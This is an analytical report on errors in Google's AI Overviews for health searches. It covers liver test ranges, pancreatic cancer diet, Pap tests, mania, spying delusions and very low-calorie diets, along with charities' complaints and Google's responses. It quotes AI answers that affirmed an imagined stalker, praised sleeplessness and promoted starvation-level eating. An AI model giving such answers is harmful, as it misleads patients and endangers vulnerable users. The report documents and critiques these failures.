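Differences in units also best explain the claim that results could differ from what is normal in Britain by "up to a factor of 10". No two ALT limits in the table above differ by nearly that much. But American laboratories report albumin in grams per decilitre and British ones in grams per litre, so an American range of 3.5 to 5.0 becomes 35 to 50 in Britain. The gap is larger for bilirubin, because one milligram per decilitre equals about 17 micromoles per litre. The patients Harman and colleagues scanned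 had an average bilirubin of 12 micromoles per litre, which is unremarkable. Someone who compared that 12 with an American upper limit of 1.2 and overlooked the units would think it was ten times the limit.

This is an inference, because the charity doesn't explain how it arrived at the figure. If it is right, the claim is accurate about the numbers a patient might see but misleading about medical standards, which differ far less. Confusion over units would also tend to frighten people more than reassure them, but it could still hide a problem. For example, an albumin of 28 grams per litre is low but looks high next to a range of 3.5 to 5.0.

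The last claim was that 20% of people with results outside the range have a completely healthy liver. The charity gives no source, and British studies don't give a matching figure. In a study from Tayside, Scotland, that Newsome and colleagues cite, only 3.9% of people with an abnormal ALT or AST were diagnosed with significant liver disease within five years. BALLETS, a study of 1,290 patients with abnormal tests in Birmingham and London, found specific diseases such as viral or autoimmune hepatitis in 5%. These figures suggest that far more than 20% have no serious disease.

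That doesn't mean their livers are completely healthy. The Tayside study counted diagnoses, and doctors may have missed some cases. The 5% in BALLETS leaves out fatty liver disease and damage from alcohol, which Harman and colleagues say explained most of the abnormal results. The share with a healthy liver depends on whether a mildly fatty liver counts as healthy. Another Tayside project did report a figure of 20%, but that was the share of all liver blood tests that gave an abnormal result. The charity may have confused the two, though nothing in its report confirms this.

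None of these percentages is very reassuring. Newsome and colleagues report that more than half of patients who arrive with end-stage liver disease and no earlier diagnosis already had abnormal liver tests in their records. Liver UK describes one such patient, Stephen, who had type 2 diabetes. His results were abnormal in 2014, but nobody referred him for further assessment. In 2024 he learned that he had cirrhosis, and he died within four months, aged 62.

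### Google's reply

Google told Gizmodo that "the vast majority" of AI Overviews provide accurate information. It also said its clinicians had found that the information in many of the examples was "not inaccurate" and was supported by good websites. Google didn't say whether the liver answer was one of those examples. The summary for that query had already disappeared when Google made the statement.

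If the numbers came from a page like Mayo's, Google's defence is correct in a narrow sense, because the summary accurately repeated a respected hospital's ALT range of 7 to 55. The charity objected to what a patient would conclude from it. Someone who reads "normal: 7 to 55" next to their own result of 50 is likely to infer that the range applies to them and that their liver is healthy, but the range supports neither conclusion. For a woman in Nottingham, 50 is well above the local limit, and even a result that is normal by local standards doesn't rule out cirrhosis.

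Google accepts that summaries can "miss some context", but treats this as a different fault from inaccuracy. The two are hard to separate for test results, because a reference range has no meaning without the group of people it describes. Mayo's page names that group in a single sentence, but according to the charity, Google's summary left it out or made it easy to overlook.

In Google's defence, single ranges are common in patient information. Global Liver Institute itself gives one ALT range, 7 to 56, for everybody, but warns that ranges differ between people and laboratories. Health New Zealand cautions that even the range printed beside a patient's result may not be exactly right for that person. Even without Google, a reader could have mistaken a normal result for proof of a healthy liver. The printed range does at least come from the laboratory that tested the sample, in the same units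 as the result.

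## The disputed answers on cancer and mental health

The liver answer misled people mainly by leaving out information. Charities made a more serious complaint about several other AI Overviews, saying they gave patients false or dangerous information. Most of these errors are fairly clear, but the dietary advice for people with pancreatic cancer is harder to judge because some respected American hospitals publish similar advice.

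### Pancreatic cancer and high-fat foods

Pancreatic Cancer UK objected to an AI Overview that told people with the disease to avoid high-fat foods and listed examples. In the Patient Information Forum's 2025 report, the charity called this "the exact opposite of recommendations". It said many patients need high-fat foods, including everything on Google's list, to gain or maintain weight.

Roeyen, Berrevoet and colleagues (2022) report in *Expert opinion on management of pancreatic exocrine insufficiency in pancreatic cancer* that 80% of patients with pancreatic cancer have lost weight by the time they first see a doctor about it. More than a third have lost over a tenth of their body weight. Some of this loss comes from poor appetite and from changes in the body's chemistry that break down muscle and fat.

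Pancreatic cancer can also impair digestion. The pancreas normally releases enzymes into the gut, including lipase, which breaks down fat. A tumour can block the duct that carries them, especially if it grows in the head of the pancreas, where 78% of these tumours are. Fat then passes through the gut undigested, and the body doesn't absorb its calories. Signs include bloating, cramps after eating and pale, floating stools, according to Cancer Research UK's *Living with pancreatic cancer*. About three in four people with advanced pancreatic cancer lack enough enzymes, according to *Pancreatic exocrine insufficiency*, a review by de la Iglesia, Vujasinovic and colleagues (2026) based on recent European guidelines.

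The standard treatment is pancreatic enzyme replacement therapy (PERT), rather than eating less fat. Patients take capsules of enzymes from pig pancreases with every meal and snack. A healthy pancreas releases roughly 360,000 to 960,000 units of lipase after a meal, but the dose can be lower because fat digestion fails noticeably only when output falls below a tenth of normal. Roeyen and colleagues recommend starting with 40,000 to 50,000 units per main meal, or about two medium-strength capsules. An American panel suggests 48,000 to 72,000 units, and more for fattier meals (Gallagher, Yaceczko and colleagues, 2026, *Pancreatic enzyme replacement therapy in pancreatic cancer*).

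British guidance is consistent on this point. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the NHS in England, tells doctors to offer the enzymes to people with inoperable tumours, and to consider them before and after surgery for everyone else. Pancreatic Cancer UK's *What diet should I eat with pancreatic cancer?* says the cancer is not a reason to avoid any food, but people who have lost weight should avoid low-fat products. Dorothy House's *Pancreatic cancer nutrition* (2026), a leaflet from an English hospice, answers "NO" to the question of whether to follow a low-fat diet.

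The European review agrees that people taking enough enzymes generally don't need to restrict fat, and it warns that strict diets may harm those already malnourished. All four authors have received fees from Abbott, which sells enzyme capsules, but NICE separately reached a similar position on enzymes.

The opposite advice, to eat more fat, is also incomplete without the enzymes. A patient who eats butter and cream but takes no enzyme capsules may get cramps and diarrhoea and absorb little of the extra energy. Many patients do not get enough enzymes. Roeyen and colleagues cite a British study in which only 45.3% of people with inoperable tumours had a prescription for them, and de la Iglesia and colleagues cite an American study in which only 5.5% of patients received an adequate dose.

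Google's advice would have seemed to work for these patients. De la Iglesia and colleagues note that people who lack enzymes may have no digestive symptoms if they cut down on fat. A patient who followed the summary could therefore feel better while still losing weight, and a doctor would have fewer signs that the patient needed treatment.

#### How diet could affect treatment

Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK said that someone who followed the advice might not get enough calories and might then "be unable to tolerate either chemotherapy or potentially life-saving surgery", Health Tech World reports. Fitness also affects the choice of drugs. For cancer that has spread, NICE's guideline recommends FOLFIRINOX, a demanding four-drug combination, only for people who are fully active or nearly so. Patients who aren't well enough for it may get a combination that includes gemcitabine, and the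 frailest get gemcitabine alone.

Fitness matters even more for surgery, which offers the only realistic chance of a cure. Roeyen and colleagues put five-year survival at about 20% for people who have surgery followed by chemotherapy, and at 3% for those whose cancer has spread. The gap is partly because surgeons operate on people with less advanced disease.

The evidence that better nutrition prolongs life is weaker than the charity's warning implies. Roeyen and colleagues found only a few small trials of enzymes in patients with inoperable tumours, and the results conflicted. In a combined analysis of four of the trials, enzymes had no significant effect on survival, weight or quality of life. In another analysis that included observational studies, patients who took enzymes lived 3.8 months longer, but they may have been healthier to begin with. These studies tested enzymes, not diets,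 so they don't measure the effect of avoiding fat. Jewell's warning is a reasonable inference from how the disease works, and doctors act on the same reasoning, but trials haven't confirmed it.

#### Google's defence

Of the disputed answers outside the liver searches, Google defended this one in the most detail. It told Tom's Guide that the summary accurately cited reputable sources, including Johns Hopkins University and a pancreatic cancer organisation that cited Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. Google said that the role of fatty food was "nuanced" and that the summary discussed different types so that readers could see what might apply to them.

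Google didn't name the pages, but two fit its description. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Pancreatic Cancer Nutrition* warns that "fried, greasy and fatty foods may cause digestive issues", then recommends olive oil, avocado, nuts and fatty fish. Let's Win's *What to Eat—and What to Avoid—When You Have Pancreatic Cancer* (2024), which quotes a Cedars-Sinai dietitian, advises against loading up on fried food and saturated fat but presents healthier fats as an easy way to add calories. Neither page tells patients to avoid fat in general.

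Other American cancer centres give advice closer to the answer the charity saw. UCLA Health's *People diagnosed with pancreatic cancer face added challenge* lists high-fat meats and cheeses among foods to avoid, and Moffitt Cancer Center's *What foods to eat to fight pancreatic cancer* has a section headed "Avoid sugars, carbohydrates and fats". Gemini could have taken the advice from a hospital's website rather than making it up.

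The American pages and British guidance partly cover different questions. Yaceczko, a dietitian who contributed to UCLA's list, also co-wrote the American consensus on enzymes, which recommends a higher dose for fattier meals. Greasy food can worsen symptoms in someone whose enzymes are too low, but it can help the same person gain weight once the dose is right. The American Institute for Cancer Research says on its website that some patients need to avoid excess fat because they lack enzymes, and that replacing the enzymes often resolves the symptoms.

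The dietary advice still differs between organisations. Pancreatic Cancer UK's *Tips for diet for pancreatic cancer and weight loss* encourages butter, whole milk, pastries and ice cream, while Johns Hopkins recommends low-fat dairy and limiting sweets. The charity suggests olive oil, nuts and oily fish mainly for people who also have a condition such as heart disease.

Jewell called the summary "completely incorrect". EMARKETER's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries* said the advice "isn't wrong but lacks crucial context". The advice is wrong as a general rule for people with pancreatic cancer, because most of them have lost weight and need the calories. It is less certain whether Google's summary stated it as a general rule, because the charity's 2025 report reproduces only a single panel and the complete text isn't public. If the summary went on to recommend healthier fats, as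 Google says, the charity's account leaves out something important. But Google may have been describing a later version, since the same query can produce different text each time.

### The Pap test and vaginal cancer

The Eve Appeal searched for "vaginal cancer symptoms and tests", and Google's summary listed a Pap test as one of the tests. On its website, The Eve Appeal gives this as an example of AI getting health information wrong and states that a Pap test "is not a test for vaginal cancer."

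A Pap test checks cells from the cervix, the neck of the womb, for changes that could become cervical cancer, so that doctors can monitor or treat them first. The Patient Information Forum says doctors still use it in America, but that in England, Scotland and Wales it is part of an older form of screening from before 2019. The NHS now tests cervical samples for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes cervical cancer, according to Sylhet Mirror's *Cervical screening knowledge gap ‘costing lives’* (2025). Google's summary therefore named a test for a different cancer, and British readers would probably not be offered that test as routine screening.

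Screening is for people without symptoms. It separates those who need further checks from those whose risk is low enough to wait several years for the next test. Someone with symptoms needs a doctor to find the cause. For suspected vaginal cancer, the doctor examines the vagina and takes a tissue sample from anything that looks abnormal.

If a woman has unusual bleeding a few months after a clear screening result and reads that a Pap test is a test for vaginal cancer, she may wrongly conclude that her doctor has already ruled it out and decide not to go back. But the laboratory looked for HPV in a sample from her cervix, and nobody checked her vagina for a tumour. Even for cervical cancer, a clear result only means that the risk is low. Healthwatch RBKC's *Cervical Cancer Screening* (2024) lists bleeding between periods, after sex or after the menopause, changes in discharge, and pain during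 sex among the symptoms of cervical cancer. Vaginal cancer can cause similar symptoms, and a recent clear result is not a reason to ignore any of them.

Many readers wouldn't have spotted the mistake. A YouGov survey for The Eve Appeal found poor understanding of what cervical screening is for, according to Healthwatch RBKC, a patient watchdog in west London.

Athena Lamnisos, the charity's chief executive, called the answer "completely wrong information", according to Search Engine Journal. That fairly describes what a patient would take from it. The test may have been listed because a doctor who examines a woman with these symptoms may take a cervical sample at the same appointment, but such a sample can't rule out vaginal cancer.

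When Tom's Guide later searched for vaginal cancer symptoms, an AI Overview still appeared, but it gave the correct purpose of Pap tests. Google may have fixed the answer, or the improvement may have been chance, because The Eve Appeal got a different response each time it repeated its search.

### Mind's mental health examples

Mind contributed several examples to the 2025 report. In some, the information was reasonable in general but unsafe for the people most likely to need it.

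The clearest case is the summary for "I'm being spied on", which accepted the spying as real and discussed how to find the spy. People with psychosis can have delusions, false beliefs that they hold firmly despite evidence against them, and these commonly involve being watched or followed. A page of advice about hidden cameras could strengthen such a belief and give the person new places to look for proof. But some people who search for this really are being watched, perhaps by a violent partner who has put tracking software on their phone, and they need that advice.

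Four words aren't enough for Google to tell these two people apart. It could show no summary, or one that is safe for both. Such a summary could leave open whether the spy exists. It might acknowledge that the feeling is frightening, suggest talking to a trusted person, and give contacts for the police, a domestic abuse helpline and mental health services.

Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates technology for families, tested similar searches between May and July 2026, using accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. According to its report, *Google Search*, no AI Overview appeared for "Everyone is out to get me. I think I'm being followed". That could reflect Google's stated policy of withholding summaries from people who seem vulnerable. The researchers counted the lack of an Overview in such cases as a weakness, because what appeared instead was unpredictable. Some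 searches brought up a crisis helpline and others only a list of links, a few to forums.

#### The length of a manic episode

According to Google's summary for the query "manic episode", mania lasts for a week. Mania is a period of extremely high mood and energy in which people may sleep very little, spend recklessly or take dangerous risks. Mind says that an episode must last at least a week to count as mania, so the summary presented the minimum length as the typical one. Someone who reads the summary may expect the episode to end by itself after a week and put off getting help.

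Even the correct wording can mislead a worried relative into waiting a week before calling a doctor. The one-week minimum helps doctors decide on a diagnosis, but a person can come to serious harm before the week is over.

A definition is also easier to get right than a response to someone who is unwell. In Common Sense Media's tests, a tester boasted of going three days without sleep, and the AI Overview replied "grindset locked in!", slang praising relentless work. AI Overviews offered suitable help for only 11% of the 32 prompts about mania.

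#### Very low-calorie diets

Mind also reported that AI Overviews regularly promote harmful diets to people with eating disorders. It cited a summary that recommended eating only one 500-calorie meal on some days. Mind says that eating fewer than 1,200 calories a day is considered starvation. It blames the large amount of poor nutrition content online, although the recommendation also resembles well-known fasting plans that allow very little food on certain days of the week.

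Doctors sometimes supervise diets of fewer than 1,200 calories for people with obesity or diabetes, so that figure is not an absolute limit. But to someone with anorexia, a fasting plan can look like medical approval to stop eating. The report doesn't include the search terms, so it isn't clear whether they hinted at an eating disorder.

Earlier searches could provide that hint. Common Sense Media found that AI Overviews treated each search separately, whereas AI Mode used the rest of the conversation. After searching for extreme weight loss, a tester asked about a red mark on their knuckles. The AI Overview listed eczema and contact dermatitis, which are sensible answers to that question alone. AI Mode linked the mark to the earlier searches, identified it as a sign of repeated self-induced vomiting and urged the tester to seek emergency care. Google already had a product that could handle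 this case better, but using that method more widely would require Google to draw conclusions about people's health from their search history, which some people would not welcome.

#### Links to the wrong service

Mind judged the text of the AI Overviews for "hearing voices" and "psychosis" broadly correct but objected to where they sent people. One recommendation was Voice Collective, a service only for young people, but the link went to Childline instead. Mind also considered the health website WebMD untrustworthy, which is more a matter of opinion.

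Common Sense Media found the same kind of fault a year later. AI Overviews and AI Mode sometimes gave the number of an American eating disorder helpline that had closed permanently in 2023. An adult who calls a children's service, or anyone who calls a closed helpline, may not try again. Google told the organisation it had made changes to address some of the prompts in its report, but Common Sense Media didn't check those changes before publication.

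### Mind's two-minute test and its commission

In early 2026, Mind's staff looked for errors again. Patient Information Forum's *Mind charity launches first global inquiry into AI and mental health* quotes Rosie Weatherley, who manages the charity's information content. She asked her team to spend 20 minutes on searches that they knew people with mental health problems tend to make. Within two minutes, she wrote, four people had each found a false or harmful answer:

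- Starvation was healthy.
- Chemical imbalances in the brain cause mental health problems.
- A colleague's imagined stalker was real.
- 60% of benefit claims for mental health conditions came from people who were faking illness.

The answer praising starvation could directly harm someone with an eating disorder, and the false claim about benefits could discourage people from applying for money they need. The claim about chemical imbalances is an oversimplification that many health websites have repeated, so the AI summary could have copied it accurately from one of them. The stalker answer closely matches the earlier one about spying, which suggests that Google hadn't solved that problem since the 2025 report.

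Experts found bad answers quickly in the test, but it doesn't measure how common those answers are. Weatherley's account doesn't include the wording of the searches or the number that produced good answers.

Mind (2026) announced a year-long commission on AI and mental health on 20 February, saying that growing numbers of people were asking it for help after receiving misleading or dangerous advice from AI. When the commission formally launched on 9 July, the charity reported in *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026) that nearly 10% of the safeguarding concerns it had received since January involved AI, compared with none before 2026. Mind gave no totals. The concerns covered AI tools in general, so they can't be attributed to Google's summaries.

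The commission's members include the technology writer Jamie Bartlett, Elena Simperl of King's College London and David Gilbert, a researcher with personal experience of mental health problems. According to Mind's *Mental Health in the Age of AI commission*, they will examine how AI affects the way people seek help, how to keep users safe and whether AI widens inequalities in mental health support. The commission took evidence from August to November 2026 and will publish an interim report in January 2027. A second call for evidence runs from February to May, and the final report is due in July 2027.

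### How the MS Society changed an answer

The MS Society had more success with the summary that wrongly treated primary and secondary progressive multiple sclerosis as successive stages. Primary progressive MS gets steadily worse from the start, while secondary progressive MS follows an earlier form in which symptoms come and go. The charity warned that a patient who believed the summary might pursue the wrong treatment or give up treatment altogether.

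The 2025 report shows a correct AI Overview that appeared after the charity published its own page on the question. Google's search system probably found the page and gave it to the model as source material. The charity says it "retrained the result", but a new page doesn't immediately retrain Gemini. A firmer test would have been to repeat the search many times before and after publication and check whether the correct summaries cited the new page.

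The method suits a narrow question with one right answer that few existing pages address directly. It may do little where reputable sources disagree. Pancreatic Cancer UK last updated its dietary advice in March 2025, but the Guardian still reported AI Overviews advising patients to avoid fat in January 2026. A new page also can't fix the response to "I'm being spied on", because the right answer depends on who is asking.

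Charities must also know about an error before they can write a page to correct it. The MS Society found this one by chance and said that looking for such mistakes was not sustainable for organisations with limited resources.

### Kinds of error

The table groups the answers by what went wrong and shows how much evidence is public for each.

| Kind of error | Answer | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
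| Reversed advice | People with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat foods | One screenshot in the 2025 report, and a similar example in the Guardian |
| Wrong test | A Pap test is a test for vaginal cancer | The Eve Appeal's own search, with different answers when repeated |
| Lost qualification | Mania lasts for a week | Mind's description |
| Wrong audience | How to identify a spy | Mind's description, and a similar result in its later test |
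| Wrong audience | One 500-calorie meal on some days | One screenshot |
| Wrong audience | A young people's service for anyone who hears voices | Mind's description |
| False fact | Primary and secondary progressive MS are successive stages | One screenshot before the correction and one after |

A single screenshot is good evidence that Google showed an answer once, but it gives little evidence of how many people saw it. Google complained about incomplete screenshots and defended the pancreatic answer, but has not said which examples its clinicians judged "not inaccurate". No specific public response to the Mind or MS Society examples has emerged.

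Some errors fit more than one category. Radiotherapy UK found a summary that described skin reactions to radiotherapy as "redness", which the charity says is true only of white skin, so without that qualification the summary suited only some readers. Other errors were easier to classify because the claims were false. Sarcoma UK objected to a suggestion that injuries might promote sarcoma, a type of cancer, and called the idea very outdated and unsupported by clinical evidence. Lyme Disease Action found a claim that antibiotic resistance can play a part in Lyme disease, although there is no evidence that the bacteria develop it.

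Each kind of error needs a different check. A doctor can spot a wrong test or a false claim in a summary without opening the links. A reviewer may have to compare the summary with the pages it cites to find a qualification that was left out. Neither check would catch an answer written for the wrong audience, because the text may be true and match its sources. A reviewer would also have to consider who is likely to type the search, and in what state of mind.

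The answer about pancreatic cancer could belong in two rows. By British standards, it reversed the correct advice, and to fix that Google would need to give British sources more weight when people in Britain search. If the summary came from the American pages, it may instead have dropped their distinction between fried food and healthier fats, or failed to mention enzymes. Google could have corrected those omissions without changing its sources.

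## How charities and the Guardian found the errors

Several charities came across bad AI Overviews by accident. Lyme Disease Action found one in spring 2025, after another charity asked for help finding people who had had drug-resistant infections. A member of staff replied that resistance has no bearing on Lyme disease, then, out of curiosity, typed "Is AMR [antimicrobial resistance] a factor in Lyme disease?" into Google. The summary began with "Yes". Sarcoma UK found its example while researching common misunderstandings about the disease. The Eve Appeal tested the summaries deliberately and, according to the Patient Information Forum, found a mistake immediately.

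Charity staff are good at spotting errors like these because they know the right answers and what patients tend to ask. But each charity covers only its own subject, and none published a count of the correct answers.

### The March meeting and the May report

In March 2025 the Patient Information Forum and Marie Curie, an end-of-life charity, hosted an online meeting about AI Overviews. Seventy organisations attended, including NHS bodies and national charities. According to the Patient Information Forum's *Roundtable*, Stephanie Parker of Marie Curie outlined concerns about the quality of the overviews and whether they led people to further help. Sean Barber, who works on search visibility at Macmillan Cancer Support, discussed how the sector could promote credible information.

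The two hosts and Macmillan then compiled an 18-page report containing complaints from 11 organisations, which they finished in May. Most of the complaints concern false or misleading statements, but Melanoma Focus objected to the choice of sources. The charity produces the UK's national guidelines on uveal melanoma, a rare eye cancer, but Google's answer on the disease omitted them. It linked to an out-of-date 2016 journal article, Wikipedia and an American organisation.

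The charities wrote that AI could improve people's health and that they wanted to work with Google. They made seven requests:

- Suspend AI summaries on health topics in the UK until Google has resolved the accuracy and safety issues.
- Agree a framework for verifying trusted health information in the UK.
- Give priority to verified UK sources.
- Send people with critical health queries to content that the NHS has approved.
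- Show context and sources of support at every stage.
- Warn explicitly that health summaries may be wrong and are not authoritative or regulated advice.
- Tell people how to find a healthcare professional.

They also asked whether Google could recognise a medical emergency or a problem with medication and direct the person to NHS 111, the health service's urgent advice line, or to a charity's helpline. They wanted an obvious way to turn the summaries off. Some feared that so many health summaries would eventually lead to advertising for "wellness" products.

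Suspension was the most drastic request, and the charities later gave it less prominence. It is missing from the British Liver Trust's list of demands in January 2026 and from the forum director's list of the coalition's requests that May, in *AI models providing health information must operate within a regulatory framework* (Randall, 2026). The charities may simply have been shortening the list, since all seven requests are still on the forum's web page, *Google AI search results and the health sector*.

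The forum has a stake in the second and third requests because it runs the PIF TICK, the quality mark it put forward in the report when offering to help Google define a "trusted publisher". That doesn't make the proposal bad. According to the forum, both NHS England's content standard and the criteria for the health shelf on YouTube, which Google owns, build on the scheme. Google therefore already uses something similar for videos.

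### Web traffic and helpline calls

About half of the organisations at the March meeting reported a fall in web traffic, and 70% of those blamed AI Overviews rather than other changes. That is about 25 organisations, if all 70 answered. Around 10%, or seven organisations, reported fewer calls to their helplines. The report doesn't say how large the falls were or how the organisations ruled out other causes, so these figures are best read as the opinions of people who watch their own traffic closely.

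The charities worried that people who find an answer on Google may never learn that a helpline exists. Research by Ipsos for the forum found that the NHS directs only one in ten people to patient support groups. Most people who reach such a group find it through their own searches.

In August 2026, Blood Cancer UK told McPhee that views had fallen by 53% on its leukaemia page and 32% on its myeloma page, while views of its general information hub had stayed fairly steady. The charity concluded that it was losing the narrow, factual searches that AI Overviews answer directly. The hub's steady traffic supports this, because a general loss of interest should have reduced it too. But Ruby Harrison-Stock of Save the Children, which has also lost visits, said it wasn't possible to isolate AI as the cause while search habits, algorithms and platforms were also changing.

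Google disputes that there has been a large overall decline. Google's *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* says that total clicks from its ordinary results to websites have been "relatively stable" from one year to the next, and that reports of dramatic falls often rest on flawed methods. Google and the charities could both be right, since the total can hold steady while health charities lose visitors and other sites gain them.

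### The member survey

Between August and October 2025, the Patient Information Forum asked its members about AI Overviews, and 62 organisations replied. Nearly half had seen inaccuracies or misinformation about their own subject, according to the forum's *Nearly half of PIF members report misinformation in AI overviews* (2025). The British Liver Trust gives the figure as 49%, which would be about 30 organisations.

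The 49% is a share of organisations, not an error rate. An organisation that had seen one bad summary in a year counts the same as one that saw them every week. Members who had noticed a problem were also probably more likely to reply, especially after the forum had held meetings on the subject for months.

Nearly one in ten respondents, or about six organisations, said they had evidence that misinformation in AI Overviews had affected their users. This is the closest the charities came to documenting harm, but the published results don't describe the cases. More than one in five respondents had warned their users about likely errors in AI-generated health information.

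More than six in ten of the organisations reported a drop in visits to their websites, most often of 11% to 25%, and one in ten said the drop was affecting their income. Yet more than six in ten had noticed no fall in demand for their services, although some reported declines at helplines and on user forums. Similarly, Blood Cancer UK later saw use of its online community grow while visits to its pages about particular cancers fell.

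### What Google knew before January 2026

Google received the charities' complaints at least five months before the Guardian's first article, though the forum has given two dates. On its campaign page, the forum says the report "was presented to Google in July 2025". Randall wrote that the coalition presented a dossier with screenshots in May 2025. The coalition may have sent the report in May and met Google in July, or one of the dates may be wrong. The forum also sent the report to Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, and to the communications regulator, Ofcom.

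Google already knew about at least one of the problems when the charities wrote the report. The charities complained that the summaries favoured American sources, and said Google had called this "a target for change".

Google staff also spoke at an online event for forum members, *Making the Most of Google Search*, which appears to have taken place before the Guardian's investigation. A search partnerships manager, a director of Google Health and a clinical specialist discussed how Search was changing and how publishers could do well in its AI features. The invitation said that the meeting would not be recorded and that Google would take questions but could not address "individual or specific issues", so a charity could not have used the event to get a particular dangerous answer dealt with.

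Google has not publicly replied in detail to the 2025 report. Randall says Google removed potentially dangerous content only after the Guardian's investigation. The timing suggests that publicity prompted the removal, but Google hasn't explained its decision and could have made earlier changes without announcing them.

Most people could not read the full report during these months. In the British Heart Foundation's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI summaries on search engines*, which appears to date from December 2025, Randall said the forum was making the report public. But on 29 January 2026 the British Liver Trust wrote that it was "being made available to the public for the first time". The forum's web page shows everyone the requests and the list of supporters but restricts some material to members, which may explain the difference.

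### How the Guardian worked

The Guardian's reporters ran health searches and sent the summaries to outside reviewers. According to Search Engine Journal, the newspaper also reported that the same search could produce different summaries at different times, drawn from different sources. It isn't clear whether the reporters noticed this themselves or learned it from The Eve Appeal, which also got varying summaries for its own search. Coverage of the investigation doesn't give the number of searches, the dates, the devices or the number of summaries that the reviewers thought were sound.

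Randall describes the investigation as "based on our evidence", and the forum says that it and its coalition supported the work and that it is still working with Andrew Gregory, the newspaper's health editor, on further articles. The May 2025 report had already covered three of the best-known subjects in the January coverage (pancreatic cancer, liver tests and mental health), but not the Pap test. The charities most likely told the reporters where to look, and the reporters then ran the searches themselves. If so, the answers about liver tests and pancreatic cancer were still causing concern at least five months after Google had received complaints about them.

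Some of the reviewers weren't independent, because they were judging answers that their own organisations had already criticised. They were well qualified, though, and anyone can compare their verdicts with published medical guidance. A more rigorous test would have mixed the disputed summaries with ordinary ones and given them to clinicians who didn't know which were which.

### What the examples can prove

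One genuine screenshot proves that an error occurred. An error that could lead a cancer patient to eat too little matters, however many other answers were right.

A collection of such screenshots can't show how often errors occur, because nobody recorded how many searches it took to find them. Suppose each of the 70 organisations had run 20 searches and 1% of the summaries were wrong. They would have found about 14 errors, enough for a report like theirs. If each had run a single search, the same 14 errors would mean that 20% of the summaries were wrong. The charities' evidence is consistent with either rate. To estimate the rate, researchers have to choose the queries before they see the answers and then grade every answer, as several later studies did.

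The choice of queries also matters, because charity staff know which questions cause problems and some wordings make mistakes more likely. A question such as "Is AMR a factor in Lyme disease?" suggests a connection that a patient might never have thought of. But people do ask Google leading questions, and a safe system has to handle them.

Individual errors are hard to confirm because the answers can change from one search to the next. If a bad answer appears in a fraction *p* of searches, and each search is independent, the chance of missing it in *n* searches is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a bad answer that appears one time in ten, the chance of missing it is 90% after one search and still 35% after ten. It takes 29 searches to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A Google employee could therefore run a charity's search, get a good answer and sincerely conclude that the complaint was mistaken.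 But a reporter who repeats a search often enough can also find a bad answer that very few people ever see.

The remedy is to keep a fuller record. BMJ's *Invisible prescribers* (2025), a blog post about the risks of AI summaries, includes a dated screenshot of one, which at least shows what it said on that date. A better record would also contain the exact query, the complete text, every link, the searcher's country and the results of several repeat searches. The repeat searches would let a charity report that an answer had appeared in, say, six out of ten, which Google would find much harder to dismiss.

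### Google's objections

Google's first complaint was that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots". The Guardian or the charities could settle this by publishing each full summary, if they kept it. The complaint seems partly reasonable for the pancreatic cancer answer, which Google says went on to distinguish between types of fat. But a hurried reader may have seen no more than the screenshot shows.

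The complaint is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Google's defence. Google told Tom's Guide that the examples were too partial to assess in full context, yet it also said that its clinicians had reviewed them and found many "not inaccurate". If the screenshots left out too much for Google to judge the answers, its clinicians had the same difficulty. "Many" also doesn't rule out that the clinicians found other answers inaccurate. Google had also had the charities' report for months, long enough to ask for fuller copies or run the searches itself.

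Google's second objection was that, as far as it could tell, the summaries linked to well-known, reputable sources and advised people to seek expert help. Outsiders can check any links visible in a screenshot, but a new search may return different ones. Google said its clinicians had used the "NAM credible sources framework", presumably from the National Academy of Medicine, an American advisory body. Judging by its name, the framework is for assessing sources, but a summary can still misuse a good source. The uveal melanoma answer linked to a medical journal, but the article was out of date.

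Even when the links are good, readers may not be able to confirm the answer from them. The AI company Oumi tested AI Overviews for the New York Times, and in the more recent of its two rounds, 56% of the correct answers could not be verified from the linked pages, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Gregory reported in February 2026 that Google did not deny that its disclaimers, which advise people to seek expert help, were missing when people were first shown medical advice.

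The third objection, that AI Overviews are about as accurate as featured snippets, is the hardest to check. Google made the same claim in May 2024, saying its own tests had put the two features "on par". The technology site 9to5Google pointed out at the time that Google had shared no data. Without the data, nobody outside the company can tell how many test queries were about health, or whether the testers counted a missing qualification as an error. Google has since changed the underlying model, and it hasn't said whether its January 2026 claim came from newer tests.

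Even if the claim is true, it concerns average accuracy, which the Guardian's examples didn't address. The claim would also offer little reassurance if featured snippets were often wrong about health. Researchers can compare the two features without Google's data by collecting both for the same queries, as *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) did for searches about pregnancy and baby care.

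## Which summaries Google removed and which remained

The removal that the Guardian reported on 11 January 2026 covered two queries, which differ by one word:

- "what is the normal range for liver blood tests"
- "what is the normal range for liver function tests"

The newspaper found that two shorter queries, "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", still brought up an AI Overview. LFT stands for liver function test, so people who type these want the same numbers. Google said it was reviewing the new examples, according to The Independent, but the outcome isn't public.

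Some coverage made the change sound larger than it was. EMARKETER wrote that Google had disabled summaries "for queries about liver tests", and the Patient Information Forum later wrote that they had gone from "some health topics". Android Authority more accurately said that Google had removed summaries only for specific flagged phrases. Two phrases are a tiny part of the health searches that show summaries. EMARKETER cites data from BrightEdge, a search marketing company, showing an AI Overview for 89% of the healthcare search terms it tracked in December 2025.

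### Later checks

Three other outlets ran searches of their own in the days that followed. Becker's Hospital Review reported the results of the TechCrunch check.

| Date (2026) | Who searched | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported 11 January | The Guardian | The two full questions | No AI Overview |
| Reported 11 January | The Guardian | "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" | AI Overview still available |
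| 11 January, hours after the article | TechCrunch, in Becker's Hospital Review | "Several of the same queries" | No AI Overview, but an option to ask AI Mode |
| 13 January, morning | Gizmodo | The two full questions | Short excerpts from ordinary results |
| Probably January, exact date unknown | Tom's Guide | "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" | No AI Overview |
| Probably January, exact date unknown | Tom's Guide | Vaginal cancer symptoms | AI Overview with the correct purpose of a Pap test |

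The checks gave the same result for the full questions. The result for the shorter ones is uncertain because Becker's doesn't list the queries that TechCrunch tried. If TechCrunch tried the "lft" wordings, Google may have extended the removal within hours. The difference may also be due to chance, since repeating a search sometimes changes whether Google shows a summary.

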